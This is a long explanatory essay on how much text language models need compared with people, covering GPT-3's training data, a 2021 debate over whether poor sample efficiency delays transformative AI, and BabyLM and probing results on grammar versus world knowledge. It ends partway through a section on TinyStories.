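# How much data large language models need, and whether slow learning holds back transformative AI

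## GPT-3's training data and the argument drawn from it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Its developers have it predict what comes next at every point in a huge body of writing, and adjust it so that its predictions improve. Models pick up a great deal of knowledge this way, including much of what people call common sense, but they train on far more text than any person could read. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word, so GPT-3 trained on about 225 billion words. A person reading 300 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,400 years to read that much.

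A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of performance. GPT-3 was far less sample-efficient than people. For this reason, some AI forecasters argued in 2020 and 2021 that AI would not transform the world until it could learn new things from little data, or until training budgets grew so large that inefficient learning no longer mattered.

### How a language model learns from text

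GPT-3 is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. They start at random values, and training sets them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Language models train on next-token prediction. The model reads a stretch of text, up to 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and developers average this over many positions. A probability of one half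 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates the small change to each parameter that would have lowered the loss, then makes those changes. GPT-3's batches held up to 3.2 million tokens, so the whole run took roughly 100,000 rounds of adjustment. Developers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining, and one complete pass through a dataset an epoch.

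The loss is easier to understand when converted into uncertainty among a number of equally likely next words. On a collection of text that predates the modern internet, that number was 20.5 for GPT-3 and 35.8 for the best earlier model that had not been trained specifically for that collection.

The cost of all this depends on two quantities, the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many again, or four more. Hence the usual rule:

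training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues arrive at 3.14 × 10^23 from the exact parameter count. They leave out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than a tenth to the total. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

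Training cost is proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a developer who makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times the data pays a hundred times as much. Models' need for a lot of data therefore makes them expensive to train.

### What GPT-3 read

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI started with the monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. It kept 570 gigabytes after filtering pages by how closely they resembled writing of known quality and removing near-duplicates. OpenAI then added the English Wikipedia, two collections of books from the internet, and WebText2, a set of web pages gathered by following links. The last column below is size times passes.

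| Source | Size (tokens) | Share of training mix | Passes during training | Tokens read, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 180 billion |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 23 billion |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 24 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 10 billion |

(The published figures do not quite agree with one another. A 22 percent share of 300 billion tokens would mean about 3.5 passes through WebText2, and rounding cannot explain the difference.)

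GPT-3 trained on only part of the roughly 500 billion tokens in its sources, though some writers give that total as the size of its training data. OpenAI sampled the text it thought best more heavily than the rest, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting (learning the particular text too closely) to train on better text. By the numbers in the table, GPT-3 trained on about 240 billion different tokens, and a little under a fifth of the tokens processed in training were repeats.

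By the standards of the time, this was little data for such a large model. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters but was trained on less than a sixth as many tokens.

Given some solved examples, GPT-3 picked the sensible ending to a story or set of instructions 79.3 percent of the time on a test called HellaSwag, compared with 95.6 percent for people. On a similar test with five-sentence stories, it scored 87.7 percent. It also did well on a test of practical knowledge, with questions such as whether to brush or drip sealant onto wood, although some of the web pages the test was based on were in the training data.

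GPT-3's knowledge had gaps. Brown and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. When it had to judge whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, it did little better than chance. GPT-3 therefore learned "common sense" only if the term is taken loosely, to mean a broad but uneven familiarity with how things usually go.

The GPT-3 paper lists "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" as a limitation of GPT-3 and of language models generally, and notes that GPT-3 was trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. It suggests that better algorithms might help, as might grounding the model in the physical world so that it has more than text to learn from.

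Brown and colleagues, however, distinguished the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 from the data it then needed to do a new task, and this distinction matters for any argument based on the comparison. Earlier language models had usually needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading an instruction and between 10 and 100 examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues saw this ability, called in-context learning, as a step towards the way people learn.

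### The exchange of March 2021

A short version of the argument about transformative AI appeared in March 2021, in the comments on a blog post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience. The post was about how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.

Some researchers expected the development of AGI to resemble evolution. Natural selection produced the human brain, which can learn, through blind search. Similarly, an automated search might produce a program that learns by principles its makers do not understand. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thought this unlikely. People invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm in wide use, and he expected the same of the algorithm behind AGI. Engineers would design how the system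 learns, and the system would acquire its knowledge through training, much as a person does over a lifetime.

Byrnes used GPT-3 to answer the objection that if a learning algorithm people can understand were enough for AGI, someone would have built AGI already. He replied that nobody has AGI yet for the same reason nobody had GPT-3 in 2015, when the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, had not been invented. GPT-3 used a simple algorithm with an almost absurdly simple aim, to predict the next token, and it learned a model of the everyday world. Byrnes took this as strong evidence that algorithms people write and understand can learn common sense and use it.

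Byrnes doubted that the trained GPT-3 could keep building up knowledge by itself, because it loses whatever it gathers from its input once that input has passed. Studying linear algebra changes a person's brain, and he thought an AGI would likewise have to keep changing its parameters as it worked. He did not claim that GPT-3 was on the direct path to AGI.

A commenter then asked Byrnes how he would answer an imagined critic. The commenter was probably Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whom Byrnes thanks for remarks on a draft. The critic grants that GPT-3 may have learned an impressive model of the world, but objects that this required "300,000,000 tokens of training". The critic argues that before AI can transform the world, either it must learn quickly from little data, or developers must have enough compute to train it inefficiently on medium- or long-horizon tasks, which the critic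 considers a distant prospect.

The horizon of a task is roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is one token for next-token prediction, but may be months for running a research project.

The comment's figure of 300 million tokens is a slip, since GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. 300 million is close to the amount of language that a person meets by adulthood. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) compares GPT-3's dataset with an estimate, from a 1995 study by Hart and Risley, that an average young American child hears around 6 million words a year. Twenty years at that rate make 120 million words, or 160 million tokens. Reading for ten hours a week over those years, at 300 words a minute, adds about 250 million tokens. This is crude, since infants do not read and many adults hardly do, but it gives a range. GPT-3 trained on about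 1,900 times as much language as a person hears by the age of twenty, and about 700 times as much as a keen reader hears and reads by then, so a thousand is a reasonable round figure.

The critic's objection works only with the correct figure for GPT-3's training data. Taken literally, the comment implies that GPT-3 learned its common sense from about as much language as a person gets, which would leave the critic nothing to complain about.

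Byrnes replied, among other things, that people would invent more efficient algorithms and that data for prediction was plentiful anyway. The writer who followed up in the thread argued that plentiful data would not help much if transformative AI had to be as large as a human brain, the known relation between size and data held, and training on short tasks was not enough. In that case the training run would need something like 10^30 FLOP, about three million times what GPT-3 took, which was plausible within twenty years but probably not within ten. The writer also questioned why better algorithms should arrive now, when sample efficiency seemed to have improved only slowly before. But the writer did not hold the critic's view with much confidence, and added that training on short tasks might turn out to be enough.

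### The argument, premise by premise

The critic's conclusion is about transformative AI, which is different from AGI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the starting point for much of this debate, defines it more precisely as AI that would raise the rate of economic growth about tenfold. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky describes AI that would bring a "qualitatively different future", by which he mainly means systems that can automate the work of advancing science and technology. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, an AI could qualify even if it learned in a way quite unlike a person's.

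Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models need far more data than people do to reach a comparable level.
2. Neither making the models larger nor any known method of training will close this difference.
3. A model that has finished its pretraining still needs a great deal of data for each new task.
4. AI will not be transformative unless it can learn new things quickly, from little data.
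5. The only alternative to fast learning is a vastly larger training budget, enough to train a model inefficiently on long tasks, and such a budget is far off.

It follows that transformative AI is far off too, unless someone finds a much more efficient way for machines to learn.

The critic in the thread states only part of this, omitting, among other things, the premise about new tasks, which the argument needs. GPT-3 got its general knowledge from training on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had to do that training only once, and every copy of the model has the knowledge without further training. A company that wants to use the model for an unfamiliar job cares about how much more data the finished model needs for that job. If a page of examples were enough, the thousandfold difference in reading would have little bearing on what GPT-3 could do next.

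In this argument, transformative AI must learn quickly because of the kind of work that would transform an economy. Karnofsky's examples are learning science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a person can, and then advancing science by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers. Nobody can collect a million examples of a discovery that hasn't been made yet. Cotra had her own reasons for linking transformative AI to fast learning, and whether that link holds is perhaps the least settled part of the argument.

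The alternative of a larger budget comes from the way Cotra's report treats training, which Karnofsky describes as trial and error on a massive scale. A model must try a task, or watch it, a great many times, and each try uses computation. A million tries at a task that takes a second are affordable, but a million tries at one that takes an hour cost far more, and tries at tasks that take months cost more still. With enough money, a developer could buy all the tries, however slowly the model learned. Much then depends on whether long tasks break down into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without having practised on whole essays. If research is like that, the long tries are unnecessary and the budget shrinks. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for them or find a model that needs fewer.

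## What sample efficiency means

A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a fixed level of performance on a fixed task, from a stated starting point. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, expressed this as a number for programs that learn video games and simulated control tasks:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task

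An algorithm that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score is half as sample efficient. Dorner compared how much data algorithms needed to reach a fixed score. Comparing their scores on a fixed amount of data would be harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether twice the score in a game means playing twice as well.

Losses are just as hard to compare, so Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), converted them into amounts of data. They fitted a curve showing how a reference method's loss falls as it gets more data, then used it to estimate how much data that method would need to match a new method's loss. If the reference method needs five million tokens to reach the loss that the new method reaches with one million, the new method is five times as sample-efficient.

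### The task, the level and the starting point

Estimates of sample efficiency can depend heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. Dorner estimated how fast sample efficiency was improving on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It doubled every 10 months when measured by the data needed to match an early program called DDQN, but every 18 months when measured by the data needed to match C51, a stronger program. LASER, another program, scored well after 200 million frames of play, but it had improved so evenly that it reached lower scores no sooner than its rivals.

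Tasks also differ in how many examples they require. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats efficiency as a property of the task, which is higher when a given model needs fewer examples to learn it. The paper studies fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one job. On many of its tasks the model had stopped improving by 5,000 examples, but some tasks needed far fewer than others. By the "no free lunch" theorem of learning theory, no algorithm can find the best rule for every possible task from a finite amount of data. Calling a learner sample-efficient therefore makes sense only in relation to particular tasks.

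François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and practice into new skills. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. Chollet insisted on controlling for both knowledge and practice because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can build a system that is highly skilled but copes badly with anything new.

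### Total and marginal sample efficiency

The starting point caused confusion over GPT-3. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether GPT-3 was already sample-efficient. People kept saying that neural networks need huge amounts of data, yet GPT-3 could identify fairly obscure AI safety researchers. He wondered whether each name had appeared in the training text ten times or ten thousand times. He thought ten thousand was far too high, because the names of one small community would then make up about one in every hundred thousand words of the text.

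One reply distinguished total from marginal sample efficiency. Total sample efficiency counts all the data used from an untrained start, including pretraining data. Marginal sample efficiency is how little extra data an already trained learner needs for one new fact, skill or task. According to the reply, GPT-3 was very inefficient in total but marginally efficient, in the sense just defined, since it could pick up a new text task as easily as a person. The comparison with a person was generous, given GPT-3's trouble with word senses. But the distinction is sound, and the argument about transformative AI rests on the assumption that models do badly on both measures.

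Marginal sample efficiency also depends on what the model is learning. Kokotajlo later guessed that GPT-3 could remember a name after reading it once because remembering names is part of predicting text, which it had been trained extensively to do. A different kind of skill might still take a lot of data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes that it does. His June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. The evidence is mostly job advertisements for such experts and the billions of dollars a year that an industry earns by selling their work. This shows how much data developers buy, but not how little they could manage with, which is what marginal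 sample efficiency measures.

### Compute, parameters and generalisation

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given performance. It often pulls against sample efficiency, because a learner can get more out of each piece of data by spending longer on it. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They found that

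data needed ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

Here σ is the number of updates per data point, and β and α are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. D_min is the amount of data the task demands however long the program studies it. The computation follows from the data:

compute needed ≈ 10 × parameters × batch size × σ × data needed

Raising σ reduces the data needed but increases the computation. The same program can therefore seem to use data efficiently or inefficiently, depending on whether its developers wanted to save data or computation.

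Developers of language models have mostly wanted to save computation, since text was plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) instead fixed the amount of text and set no limit on computation, and matched its baseline with about a fifth of the data. A developer trying to use less text could therefore probably have matched GPT-3 with fewer than the 300 billion tokens OpenAI chose to use.

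Parameter efficiency is how few parameters a model needs to reach a given level of performance. It can also conflict with sample efficiency. Many researchers believe that a larger model reaches the same loss from less text than a smaller one. If so, the larger model is more sample-efficient but less parameter-efficient.

Generalisation is how well a learner copes with cases unlike those it learned from. It is distinct from sample efficiency, because a model may need few examples to do well on test questions that resemble its training data and still fail on unfamiliar ones. But in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, Patel treated sample efficiency as one part of the generalisation problem. Sutskever had just said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem.

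Models' need for large amounts of training data and their odd failures outside that data may be one defect, because a learner who can apply each lesson widely needs few lessons. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models resembled the first. If that is right, the two problems have the same cause, and fixing one should help with the other.

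### What counts as one sample

For text, the natural unit is the word or the token, and the choice between them changes little. The choice of unit matters much more in other kinds of learning. A game of Go gives the player one result but takes a couple of hundred moves, so counting moves gives a total hundreds of times higher than counting games. On a common Atari test, a program is allowed 100,000 actions, which *EfficientZero*, an explanation of the program of that name, puts at about two hours of play. Each action lasts four frames, so the same two hours can be counted as 400,000 frames.

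Reinforcement learning on language models raises the same difficulty, because a sample could be a step, an attempt or a problem. Sutskever describes a model taking thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade. A count of problems also leaves out how many times each one is attempted. Patel notes that a student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one.

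The hardest choice in counting people's samples is whether to include only language. Kokotajlo proposed counting each tenth of a second of experience as one sample, which gives a twenty-year-old about 6 billion samples, including sleep. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 50 times that number, whereas counting only words gives a ratio of about 1,000. Kokotajlo was no longer sure that people were more sample-efficient at all.

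A commenter objected that this changed the data without changing the task. Someone who has spent twenty years seeing and moving can also walk, cook and hold a conversation, none of which GPT-3 learned from its text. A fair comparison would judge skill with text against the amount of text, or all skills against all experience, and the commenter thought people would be more sample-efficient either way. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a network as large as a brain on anything like a person's experience, so nobody knew how well it would do. The commenter's standard for a fair comparison seems right, but Kokotajlo's answer means that the result of the wider comparison is still a guess.

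### Repeated, replayed and imagined data

A learner can also go over the same data many times, so the amount of data it uses can be counted with or without repeats. In an example from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), reading a thousand-word article ten times uses one article but ten thousand words of exposure. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on about as much text as a child meets, has used both counts. In the first contest, in 2023, seeing the same text twice generally did not use up more of a model's allowance, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) introduced a limit that included repeats. Entrants using the smallest collection, of 10 million words, now had to submit results from a model that had processed at most 100 million words in total.

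The organisers had noticed that entries using more computation did better, and they thought that no child hears everything hundreds of times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the new limit but still doesn't cap computation, partly because words are easier to count than FLOP. Whether repeats count hardly matters for GPT-3, since they made up less than a fifth of its training text.

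What counts as a sample matters a great deal for programs that practise against themselves. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself about 40 million times. Steven Byrnes imagined later work proving that it needed only 100 games against an outside program to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. By the same reasoning, a person who learned the rules in 15 minutes and then spent 8,000 years playing imaginary games would not be a quick learner.

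Others in the discussion replied that people may also rehearse mentally without knowing it. Tetris players dream about falling blocks, people think of solutions after a break, and the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experience. Estimates of how little data a person needs usually leave out any such rehearsal.

Byrnes doubted that such replay could go on unconsciously. He later pointed out that people replaying a memory are not paying attention to their surroundings, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. This is a strong reply unless the brain can rehearse far faster than events happen. One commenter thought it might, but Byrnes found that implausible.

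Byrnes is right to include the imagined games when comparing how brains and programs learn. Leaving them out is more useful for the argument about transformative AI, where the scarce resource is real experience, such as the results of experiments or months spent running a project. Imagined practice uses computation but no real experience, so it should be counted as part of the training compute.

### Learning to drive

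Patel's essay uses driving as one of its main examples. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have trained their systems on vastly more. This comparison leaves out the some 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, what people tend to do and what a road is for. Patel argues that even with those years included, the teenager has used at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than the companies.

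A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not so clearly for Waymo. A person is awake for about 93,000 hours in sixteen years. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at 25 miles an hour is 400 million hours, or about 4,000 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is 8 million hours, or only about 90 times as much. Waymo reaches Patel's range only if its billions of simulated miles count as data. Neither company necessarily trains on every mile, so these figures are loose. The starting point also matters a great deal, because counting only the 20 hours of practice makes each ratio nearly 5,000 times larger.

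A driverless taxi also has to drive better than a new teenage driver. New teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced adults, and the public would be unlikely to accept a taxi that crashed as often.

Sutskever puts the teenager's practice at 10 hours and adds that evolution may have supplied some of the ability the teenager starts with. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, after seeing rather little of the world. He therefore puts more weight on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

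Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, but he argued in 2026 that AI would still do worse in a fair comparison. A fair comparison would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

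The writer Byrnes was answering disagreed about the reason, arguing that a network that steers a car has to fit in the car's computer, and that a small network may need more data to make up for its size. This writer gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard computers have. Two years of nonstop driving would be 17,500 hours, well under the teenager's 93,000, though all of it would be driving. Byrnes rejects the idea that size or cost is the obstacle. The writer agreed with him that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning on the job and navigating through space, but they disagree about how much of the difference those ideas would explain.

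## How many words a language model needs for grammar, facts and common sense

GPT-3 learned grammar, facts and common sense from the same 300 billion tokens, so that total does not show how much text each required. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate them by testing versions of one language model trained on very different amounts of text. The model learned most of the grammar within 100 million words but needed billions for facts and common sense.

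The model was RoBERTa, which learns by predicting some hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. Researchers at New York University had already trained twelve small versions on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. For each amount, they trained many models with different settings and sizes, and kept the three that predicted unseen text best. Zhang and colleagues compared these with RoBERTa-Base, which its developers had trained on about 30 billion words, and with three untrained networks whose parameters were random.

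### How the tests work

Models this small cannot answer questions about grammar directly, so researchers test them with classifier probing. They freeze the model, feed it sentences, and train a small separate network, the probe, to predict some linguistic feature from the numbers the model computes for each word. The ten tasks included naming a word's part of speech and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. A probe's success shows that the information is in the model, but the probe can also learn part of the task itself. The untrained networks provide a baseline, because any success a probe has on their random numbers comes from the probe.

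Description-length probing also measures how easily the probe finds the information. Suppose a sender has to transmit the correct labels to a receiver, and both can see the model's internal numbers. The sender transmits a small first portion of the labels outright and trains a probe on them. The probe's predictions then serve to compress the next portion, after which the sender retrains the probe on everything sent so far, and so on through eleven portions of growing size. The total cost in bits is

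description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels of the next portion)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct ones. If the model represents a feature clearly, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. Description length is therefore a measure of the probe's own sample efficiency.

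BLiMP tests a model's English grammar without a probe. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and a version with one small change that makes it ungrammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

SuperGLUE tests language understanding more broadly, with tasks that include answering yes/no questions about a passage, picking the more likely cause of an event, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on five of these tasks before testing it.

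To summarise the results they fitted a learning curve to the scores:

expected score after n words = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × e^(−α n^β)

P₀ is the score without training, P∞ is the level at which the curve flattens, and α and β are constants that set the curve's position and steepness. For most comparisons they also rescaled the scores so that P₀ became 0 and P∞ became 1. "90 percent of the gain" therefore means 90 percent of what this kind of model could gain from more text, which may be well short of what a person can do.

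### Grammar

On the probing tasks, the models made 90 percent of the attainable gain with fewer than 20 million words. The 2020 version of the paper used a different curve and got the same figure, so the estimate does not depend much on the choice of curve. The models needed only about 10 million words to learn features of sentence structure, but were still improving slightly on features of meaning after 100 million. Description length fell in much the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues had expected features to become easy to extract only some time after they first appeared, but found no sign of such a delay.

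The BLiMP scores are easier to interpret because they need no rescaling. The table gives the range over the three models at each size. "Islands" are constructions that a question word cannot be moved out of, which is why "What did Mary buy bread and?" is ungrammatical.

| Training text | BLiMP overall | Subject–verb agreement | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 58.5–58.7 | 52.5–54.2 | 48.5–50.8 |
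| 10 million | 71.4–72.6 | 74.5–81.1 | 46.8–53.6 |
| 100 million | 76.3–79.7 | 78.1–87.5 | 60.6–63.0 |
| 1 billion | 81.0–82.3 | 89.4–89.6 | 63.4–69.7 |
| 30 billion | 85.4 | 91.9 | 80.7 |
| People | 88.6 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

The best of the three models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and the three averaged about 10 points short. Training on 30 billion words added only 6 points to the best score. Some grammar took much longer to learn, such as islands, where the models had made only about 40 percent of their eventual gain by 100 million words. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that 90 percent of the improvement on such long-distance constructions comes before that point. At no amount of training text did the models master the finer points of quantifiers, such as why "Nobody ate at least two cookies" sounds wrong. RoBERTa-Base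 scored 69.8 percent on those, against 86.6 percent for people.

Earlier work by Warstadt and others, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, found that RoBERTa can extract many grammatical features after little training but needs billions of words before it relies on them more than on superficial cues. So a probe may find a feature long before the model makes much use of it.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues assume that a human learner also receives about 10 to 100 million words. Models therefore do not need far more data than people to learn most basic grammar, or need it only for the last ten points.

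### Facts and common sense

One of the ten probing tasks uses Winograd sentences, in which only common sense can settle what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, "it" must be the trophy. Scores on this task followed a quite different curve from the others. They barely changed with up to 1 billion words of training text and rose only between 1 and 30 billion.

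The version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 added a test of factual knowledge called LAMA, which has more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements. A model gets a point only if its first choice for the blank is the right word. On most parts of the test, scores grew fastest after 100 million words. Scores on the part closest to common sense rose by more than 5 percentage points between 1 and 30 billion words, a large gain given that the models filled in well under a fifth of those blanks correctly.

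SuperGLUE scores improved later still. On most of the tasks, the models improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and scores on only one of the five showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues thought that 10 to 100 times more text would bring further substantial gains, but they could not say what drove the improvement. Knowledge of facts may partly explain it, but improvement on LAMA was already slowing at a point where improvement on SuperGLUE was not.

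The evidence for this late rise is weaker than the evidence for the early rise in grammar. All the results above 1 billion words come from a single model, RoBERTa-Base, which was trained on news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books, so the kind of text changed along with the amount. The Winograd set is small, and its results are noisy and depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. All the models belong to one family and are tiny by today's standards.

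By contrast, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained on about 500 million tokens of text could do about as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion. Its model had about twice as many parameters as Zhang and colleagues' models. The length of training was also fixed, so the model went through the smaller dataset more than sixty times, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models stopped training once they no longer improved on unseen text. Models may therefore need billions of words partly because they need more training, some of which repeated text can supply.

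### The BabyLM contest and its test of world knowledge

BabyLM, which has separate tracks for models trained on 10 million and on 100 million words, lets researchers repeat the comparison with newer methods. It tests grammar with BLiMP and world knowledge with EWoK, which is described in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). Each EWoK item has two contexts and two conclusions. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali. If he turns left, the piano is then on his right, and if he turns right, it is on his left. The model should assign each conclusion a higher probability in the context it fits. It cannot score well just by favoring common sentences, because each conclusion is right in one context and wrong in the other.

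On this test, guessing scores 50 percent and people score 95. A simple program that only measures which words tend to occur together scored 39, so word association alone isn't enough to do well. Ivanova and colleagues tried twenty open models, and the best, with 40 billion parameters, scored 80. That result is too old to show what current models can do, but it can be compared with the small models' scores.

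*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round, limited to 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar. On EWoK, which tests common sense, scores stayed between roughly 47 and 58 percent, close to what guessing would produce.

The 2026 round looks similar. The table compares the entry with the highest overall score in the 10-million-word track, as of 8 September 2026, with two models from the 100-million-word track. Those two are the organisers' baseline, which is a small GPT-2-style model, and the entry with the best EWoK score. The 10-million-word figures come from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, and the 100-million-word figures come from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and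 Dotlačil, 2026).

| Test | Guessing | Top entry, 10 million words | Baseline, 100 million words | Best EWoK entry, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 50 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| COMPS (passing on properties to new concepts) | 50 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical actions) | 37.5 | 40.1 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
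| Entity tracking (what is in which box) | 20 | 29.4 | 16.9 | 20.9 |

The top 10-million-word entry did no better than chance on EWoK. The other entries did not do much better, and a score of 52.9 ranked sixth out of 127. A larger model does not seem to be an easy fix either. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a 360-million-parameter model trained on 10 million BabyLM words scored 69.6 on BLiMP and 50.4 on EWoK.

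Ten times as much text produced a real but modest improvement on EWoK, though its exact size is uncertain. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained the same model three times from different random starting points, and its EWoK scores spanned 1.4 points. Luck will also have raised the best score among the 55 entries. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary test because it appears noisier than BLiMP. Entity tracking is even noisier. Of three runs that differed only in their random starting point, two scored 20.8 and the third 33.6. Still, noise of this size is too small to explain the 35-point gap between the best entry and people.

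*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether BabyLM models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by saying less than the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but worse than children.

In-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a page of examples in the prompt, also seems to need billions of words of training. The organisers of the 2025 round wanted to use it instead of fine-tuning because it would have taken less compute, but Charpentier and colleagues found that it did not work reliably in models trained on so little text. They point to earlier evidence that the internal mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If that holds generally, gaining this ability is one of the reasons models need so much training text.

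Language models learn common sense late partly because people seldom write it down. Ivanova and colleagues note that text leaves out what everyone can see, such as the colour of a banana or the shape of a wheel. The twenty large models found spatial relations the hardest part of EWoK and social interactions the easiest, which fits this explanation, since people write a great deal about one another. Children can also learn where things are by looking. Low EWoK scores therefore show that today's methods learn such knowledge poorly from 100 million words of text, but not that a person could learn it from the same text alone.

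### Small models trained on curated text

If ordinary text leaves out obvious facts, developers can generate text that includes them. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. They trained models with fewer than 10 million parameters on these stories, and the models could write fluent and mostly consistent stories.

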